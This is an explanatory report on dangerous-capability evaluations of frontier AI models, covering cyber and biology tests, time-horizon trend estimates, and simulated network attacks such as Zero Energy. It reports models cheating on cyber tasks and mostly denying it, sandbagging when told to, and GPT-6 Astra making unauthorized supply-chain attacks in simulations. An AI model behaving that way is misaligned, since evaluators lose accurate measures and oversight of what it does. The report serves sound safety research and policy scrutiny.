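# What dangerous-capability evaluations show about AI's offensive potential

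## What do dangerous-capability evaluations measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. For example, a tester may give a model flawed software and see whether it finds the flaw and uses it to break in, or ask for laboratory instructions and have specialists grade the answer. AI companies, government institutes and independent organizations run these tests, mostly on frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when making decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

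A high score indicates a potential for harm, not that harm has occurred. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent framework for such tests, treats dangerous capability as this kind of potential. Whether it turns into harm also depends on where the model runs, what its user intends and what filters sit between the user and the model.

The approach goes back to Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should find out separately whether a model can cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. Their examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues put the proposal into practice with tests of hacking, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. These tests were an early template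 for later test batteries.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do when somebody asks. Shevlane and colleagues gave a reason for studying this separately from what a model is inclined to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. Other tests measure what a model does unasked. In September 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mounted unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

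### Why cyber, biology and autonomy

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them deception, persuasion and political strategy. Companies have mostly settled on a shorter list in their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review of twelve companies' policies by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates models, gives four examples of the dangers they cover: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Under these policies, a developer sets capability thresholds in advance and strengthens protections when a model reaches one. The European Union's code of practice has a slightly different list. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, it covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss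 of control.

Hacking is one of the three main areas evaluated because it is computer work, so a model can carry out much of an attack itself. It can look for a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it) and write an exploit (the code or method that uses a flaw to do something the owner did not allow).

In biology, the concern is more about what people could do with a model's help. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry consortium, compared companies' thresholds and found that, with slight variations, they concern whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The comparison with other resources matters because a model that only repeats a textbook gives little help to someone who already has the textbook.

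Autonomy, the ability to act for long periods without people, matters partly because it multiplies the other two, since an attacker whose model needs no supervision can run many attacks at once. Autonomy also affects whether a model could escape its developer's control. Evaluations usually measure it by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled human, and the doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double.

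Developers test their own models first. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this, since a company's staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders get. But the company is then judging its own product, which is the obvious argument for outside testers. In an early example from 2023, before OpenAI and Anthropic widely released GPT-4 and Claude, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center checked whether the models could spread on their own. Governments later began testing models too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Under the European code, developers now run evaluations such as standardized tests, red teaming (in which testers play the adversary) and human uplift studies, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

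### From quizzes to trials with people

The simplest test is a set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute wrote two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates score roughly 40 to 50% on them. Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they measure mainly knowledge and can become less useful over time. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the score partly reflects memory. If the questions are multiple-choice, a model can sometimes pick the right answer by a shortcut. Once models score near the top, the test no longer separates them, which is known as saturation.

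A capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle, also requires the model to act. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security defense, and the model must break through to read it. A computer can check the answer. The model cannot break through by producing text alone, so testers put it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. They also limit how long it can work by setting a token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

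The puzzles vary widely in difficulty, so a headline about "hacking competitions" can mislead. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for these differences by grading tasks according to the experience a human would need, from novice through apprentice (one to three years in the field) to expert (at least ten years).

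In biology, the equivalent is a long written task in which the institute has models write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below five means that the experiment could not work because at least one essential component is missing. Staff then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check whether the scores were accurate.

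That check was worth making because the graders are usually AI models too. Jin and colleagues had three human experts and a judge model rate how usable models' dangerous answers were. The judge ranked the answers in broadly the same order as the experts, but scored them about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than the experts did. The researchers therefore use the judge's scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Readers might want to treat automatically graded scores from other laboratories the same way.

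A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, a single attack consists of nine flags, each of which requires a series of actions. A model that does well on isolated puzzles can still fail on a range, because it has to keep track of what it has found and recover from its mistakes.

Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. At least in biology, these trials come closest to answering the question people care about. In one study, the UK institute compared people without scientific training who used frontier models to write protocols for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure, with a group that had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model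 (with a confidence interval, presumably 95%, of 2.8 to 7.9). This does not mean that the probability was 4.7 times as high. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, a hypothetical figure equal to odds of 1 to 4, the success rate with a model would be about 54%, not the 94% that comes from multiplying the probability by 4.7. The study tested whether participants could write a protocol, not whether they could carry it out in a laboratory.

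Even the most realistic biology trials don't ask volunteers to make a weapon, because such a study could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and infer what the results imply for weapons work. Cost also limits testing, and the Joint Research Centre recommends keeping the more rigorous and expensive evaluations for only some models. As a result, there is plenty of data from quizzes and puzzles but rather little from trials with people, which would generally be more useful for estimating danger.

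### From a score to harm

People who cite a test score as evidence of offensive potential are usually making a longer argument than they spell out. Written in full, it runs something like this:

1. The model did the task in the test.
2. It could do similar tasks outside the test.
3. An attacker could get it to do them.
4. This removes something that was holding the attacker back.
5. Harm becomes likelier.

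The first statement is an observation, and the other four are inferences whose uncertainty compounds. Someone who is 80% sure of each inference, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure that harm becomes more likely by this route.

How well a test result predicts performance on similar tasks outside the test depends on how closely the test matches real conditions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, one can predict a similar result on further questions from the same set. Real attackers' tasks, however, are not drawn from that set. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap". For example, they note that results from tests in which models read a program's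 source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot see the code. A test can overstate what a model can do in the real world, but a narrow test may also understate it by missing approaches that would work outside the test.

Whether an attacker could get the model to do the work depends on its safeguards and on how people access it. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. People can use a closed model only through its developer's interfaces, so the developer can watch requests and cut off users. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, so users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off the monitoring. When Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, even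 models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted a persistent adversary.

Even if an attacker gets full use of a model, the model adds to the danger only if it supplies something the attacker lacked. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. A knowledgeable model is a serious matter if they fail because they lack knowledge, but a better protocol helps them less if they lack equipment, regulated materials or laboratory skill. Question sets and hacking puzzles show almost nothing about whether a model supplies what attackers lack. Uplift trials show more because they compare people who have a model with people who don't, though only on the task the researchers chose.

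Even an attacker with fewer obstacles still faces a defender. The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack relative to defending, given the technology both sides have. A model that finds software flaws can help the owner repair them or help an intruder exploit them. The same rise in an evaluation score could in principle shift the balance either way, so we can't infer the balance from the score.

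*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is an unusually explicit attempt to get from test scores to an estimate of real-world risk. It starts from a model of cyber risk without AI, picks a test to represent each factor that AI could change, and uses the hardest task a model can solve to estimate how far that factor shifts. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous abilities, so its estimates leave out any effect of safeguards. The initial results use a single test for every factor, either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities that a model must detect, exploit or patch. The paper acknowledges that it has no test for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access, so in effect it uses a score for breaking software to estimate skill at deceiving people. The exercise is useful because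 it states these assumptions, which most uses of evaluation scores do not, and readers can therefore dispute them.

### Why passing and failing are not symmetrical

Barnett and Thiergart write that a model's success on a test sets a lower bound on what it can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can break into a system of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions, lacked the right tools, or run out of tokens just before finishing.

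On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several tries. The improvement came from better elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test records and the ability a determined user could draw out.

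A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no models that reasoned openly about intending to underperform, although its monitor could have missed subtler cases.

Success at a task doesn't necessarily demonstrate a capability if the answer was in the training data. A model that recalls a published solution to a hacking puzzle has demonstrated recall, so its success doesn't set a lower bound on its hacking ability. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that success "conclusively establishes" the capability is too strong in such cases.

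Barnett and Thiergart themselves make the other qualification, which concerns a model's failures. To assess misuse, testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. If a skilled team with a generous budget, and perhaps a version of the model without refusal training, cannot make it do something, then an amateur probably cannot either. The team's failure is much weaker evidence that a state's intelligence service would also fail. The evidence is weaker still if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, because attackers then have the same access as the testers, can take as long as they like, and can use scaffolds that did not exist when testing ended.

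## How do government evaluators turn test results into trends?

A test score describes one model at one time, but governments mostly want to know how fast AI's abilities are growing. The UK AI Security Institute first tried to answer that question publicly in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

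The institute's Trends Report plots the scores of models released between 2022 and October 2025 against their release dates. In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later, the best models succeeded about half the time. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

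The institute pools the results in its charts and doesn't label models or companies, because it wants to show broad trends rather than rank developers. It also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Both choices are defensible, but they prevent outsiders from rerunning the tests or judging how closely the tasks resemble a real attack.

Many of the charts plot the best score so far. The line rises when a new model beats the record and otherwise stays flat. This is useful to readers worried about attackers picking the best model available, but it doesn't show how a typical model performs. It also slightly overstates the best model's ability, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. To reduce the noise, the institute runs each task ten times per model in most of its tests.

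The dates can also mislead, because the charts place each model at its original release date even though the institute tested a later version of some models from before 2025. If the later version was better, the early part of the line sits too high, and progress since then looks slower than it was.

The UK AI Security Institute warns readers not to treat the Trends Report as a forecast. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the report isn't an assessment of present real-world risks either. The government also promised to publish the report regularly. No second edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the institute has released newer figures in shorter posts. In October, it was still promoting the first edition on its website.

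### From task times to a time horizon

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute took the method behind this figure from METR.

Evaluators begin by working out how long each task takes a skilled person. For the Trends Report, the institute relied on experts' estimates. By May 2026 it had timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. These times measure how difficult the tasks are for people, and a model may take much less time.

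Evaluators then run a model on every task and record how often it succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%. They use the logarithm of task length, which means that going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from one hour to two. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

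Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^k. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). If k is 1 and a model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes, its 80% horizon is 16 minutes, and it has a 20% chance of success on a task of a little over four hours. If k were 2, which makes the curve steeper, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate.

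The 64-minute figure is invented, but the 16-minute figure comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the AI Security Institute, which gives it as the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 16-minute horizon applies only to tasks like those in the institute's own set of self-contained hacking problems, and only under a fixed token budget.

### From horizons to a doubling time

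To get a trend, evaluators take the models that were the most capable of their time, plot each one's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential curve. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months, the horizon after m months is:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and its slope gives D.

Modest changes in the doubling time, D, make a large difference to the projected horizon. If D is eight months, a 16-minute horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, to about 45 minutes. If D is 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold, to about 94 minutes. After two years, the horizons would be about two and nine hours, respectively.

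If experts overestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. If they overestimated long tasks more than short ones, the newest models' horizons would be inflated the most, and the doubling time would come out too short. The 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate if k is the same for every model. That fits the institute's November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time at both levels.

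### The revision from 8 months to 4.7

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated internally that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. The institute published the estimate in May, along with results for two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both did substantially better than either the eight-month or the 4.7-month trend predicted. The institute couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

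The difference between the two estimates may partly come from their start dates. The Trends Report traced the rise in task length from early 2023, whereas the newer estimate starts in late 2024 and leaves out the slower early years. The institute had also described its earlier figure of eight months as an upper bound. The two estimates therefore don't by themselves show that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February.

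The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly robust. It is based on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, a 16-minute horizon would grow to between 84 and 122 minutes in a year. The institute calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks.

The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. Only six of the institute's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The institute has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once the institute lifted the token limit. Fitting a logistic curve requires some failures, because if a model almost never fails, evaluators can't tell at what task length its success rate would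 start to drop, or how steeply. The horizons of these two models are therefore closer to lower bounds than to measurements.

Saturation would be even worse without the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When the institute removes it, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time but understates what they can do. In its cyber ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would improve further with more. The limit probably also makes the trend look slower than it is, because recent models benefit most from extra tokens. If it shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change.

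Cheating could inflate the scores, because a model gets credit for tasks it didn't really solve unless evaluators catch it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, that all five cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

On balance, the direction and rough pace of the trend look reliable up to early 2026, but the exact horizons of the newest models and any dates extrapolated from the trend do not. The institute calls the exponential curve an imperfect model and says it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

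### Months behind the frontier

The UK institute's American counterpart published the evaluations discussed here as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

CAISI's job includes assessing both American and adversary systems, as it explained in its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its recent public evaluations have concentrated on Chinese models. After DeepSeek, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of release, though behind the leading American ones. In 2026 it evaluated the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

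CAISI expresses its main result as a lag, the number of months by which a model trails the best American ones. To calculate it, CAISI has to combine many different tests into one number, and it uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

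p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of successes and failures.

CAISI's curve has the same logistic shape as the one behind a time horizon, but CAISI infers a task's difficulty from which models succeed at it rather than from how long people take. It therefore needs no human timings and can put hacking puzzles and mathematics problems on one scale. The drawback is that its scores have no meaning outside the tests and models used to produce them, whereas a time horizon of 16 minutes refers to how long tasks take people.

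CAISI scales the scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

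### What averages hide

To calculate the overall lag, CAISI gave equal weight to five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32% after running only some of the tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The capture-the-flag result is much more relevant to offensive potential, but the overall lag combines it with the mathematics results.

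An overall lag can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model therefore lagged by about six months overall but only about four in cyber.

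Even within a single test, an average score can hide whether a model achieved the most serious outcome. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can from each flaw, and it earns partial credit for reaching milestones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 earned that score without ever achieving arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can take over the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A small rise in Kimi K3's score that included a few such successes would be more worrying than a larger rise without any.

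For the trend chart in that joint assessment, the two agencies estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for every other model drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. They gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error for this reason, but that doesn't correct the estimate if the model is unusually good or bad at the kind of task ExploitBench tests. A model's score on the same test can also vary between evaluations. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one, published the same month.

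The Trends Report doesn't name models, so readers can't see whether a rising line reflects the whole industry or one company's latest model. The UK institute named models in its May 2026 post, which lets readers tell which two broke the trend.

### What independent access adds

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. Both may have reported their scores accurately, because much of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it included two that were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen their answers in training. It also controlled the scaffolds and token budgets across models. To check its setup for mistakes, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

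Something similar happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that developers understate their own models' lag by several months.

However, CAISI has a stake in the result. The US government describes it as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and a large Chinese lag is good news for those efforts. An estimate from a second agency is therefore a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute, looking at cyber alone, put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models.

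CAISI could download DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and test them itself. For closed models, evaluators depend on the access the developer gives them. CAISI tested versions of American models that the public can't get, with system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals, which lower scores. The UK AI Security Institute sometimes gets access before a model's release, but it often can't fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). It acknowledges that it may therefore underestimate what models can do.

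Trends also depend on which version of a model a company provides. After the UK institute first reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model, which did better on its cyber tests and became the first to complete both of its cyber ranges. A point on a trend line can therefore move without the release of a new model. The UK institute cannot legally compel companies to cooperate, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British regulation.

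### What reaches the public

Even when a government has good access, the public may learn little. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI's July assessments of Chinese models still include American models for comparison, such as Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench. But outsiders now get such figures from reports about other developers' models, and only for the tests that CAISI chose for those reports.

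The White House has also kept its plans for future testing private. It finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its August 1, 2026, deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders can't judge whether results under the framework would be comparable with the UK institute's, or even with CAISI's earlier ones.

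The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is fully public but further removed from the raw data. Bengio and colleagues drew on research from around the world, so any flaws in the underlying tests also affect the trends they describe. They go further than the UK institute by setting out scenarios and forecasts for decision-makers, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Specialists across more than 30 countries and international organizations contributed, which makes it harder for one agency's choice of tests to dominate, but a review on that scale goes out of date quickly. It came out on February 3, 2026, about three months before the UK institute published its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time. At that rate, the horizon grows by more than half in three months.

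## What have AI systems done in simulated cyberattacks?

The cyber time horizons come only from short puzzles. To see whether models can also carry out longer attacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers have built simulations that resemble real attacks more closely. By November 2026, an OpenAI model had beaten AISI's hardest simulation in all 12 attempts.

### Short tasks at four skill levels

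AISI's short tasks test skills such as finding flaws in software, breaking into websites and defeating cryptography. AISI uses 70 of its 96 tasks for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks those 70 down by level. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 are at the apprentice level, 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years in the field, and eight are for experts.

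Evaluators can no longer learn much about the best models from the easier levels. Every frontier model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 99% on the practitioner tasks.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When AISI then tested GPT-5.5, it reported success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for example five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI made 105 attempts per model, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview, a difference well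 within the margin of error.

Even the expert tasks test one skill at a time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave this as one reason AISI moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own simulated networks. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, has built a test made of longer scenarios. *CyScenarioBench*, the paper that introduces it, argues that single-task tests underestimate the risk because they hide models' failures to combine tasks. But a test that hides those failures seems more likely to overestimate the risk, because it makes models look better at attacking than they are.

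### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can also record how far a failed attempt got.

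A long chain of steps requires reliability as well as skill. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step and a single failure ended the attempt, it would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time. With a 99% chance per step, it would complete them 72% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step, but they show how a fairly small improvement in reliability can make success much more common.

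In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, in two of ten attempts according to The Decoder and three of ten according to the AI Security Institute's post in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

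Ten attempts are too few to rank models with scores this close. If two models both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance, although the newer version also did something no model had done before.

The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had both failed, but they got stuck on the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment. Their failures were therefore almost no evidence of whether they could attack the equipment itself.

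Failures on cyber ranges are often hard to interpret. AISI points out that knowing where a model stalled isn't enough to determine whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or could no longer keep a long plan going. General improvements in AI might fix the second weakness without any new training in hacking.

Both ranges were easy targets by real-world standards. AISI had built weaknesses into them, and the model began with access to the network. There were no defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The attacks were also short. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, while an offensive operation can take weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would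 succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI expected undefended ranges to soon become too easy to show differences between the best models, so it built harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

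The company's corporate, management and research systems were separate. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and automated software protected the machines. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design also went through threat modeling (working out in advance how an attacker might proceed).

The most important change was that AISI planted no route for the models to find, so Zero Energy might not have had a solution. In a range with a planted route, a model can work on the assumption that a solution exists. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

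AISI tested three OpenAI models. The results appear in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Zorz gives the times and costs from the accompanying technical report:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

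GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The models that succeeded did so partly through original security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. This research makes it unlikely that the models relied on recall, since the network was new and they had no internet access.

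*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network.

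### What 12 out of 12 means

A perfect score in 12 attempts doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate on this network is p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of 12 successes in a row is:

p^12

A model with a true success rate of 90% would have a 28% chance of a perfect score, and one with a true rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 78%. This is a one-sided bound, meaning that it limits only how low the rate could be. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes gives a lower bound of 76%.

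The difference between 78% and 100% wouldn't matter much to an attacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars. It would matter more if a failed attempt alerted the victim, but no one was monitoring Zero Energy for attacks.

A larger uncertainty is how well the models would do on other networks, since all 23 successes were against the same one. Another hundred runs would give a better estimate of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra beats Zero Energy, but little evidence about whether a network designed by different people would withstand an attack. AISI also can't precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from the two results.

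### What Zero Energy left out

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first compromising the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. The test therefore measured only what they could do once inside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the head start alone doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded.

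The result is still useful despite this mistake, because real companies misconfigure routers too and expert reviewers had checked Zero Energy's design. But it does not show that the models broke into a hardened network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't measure what the public could get the released models to do. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capability.

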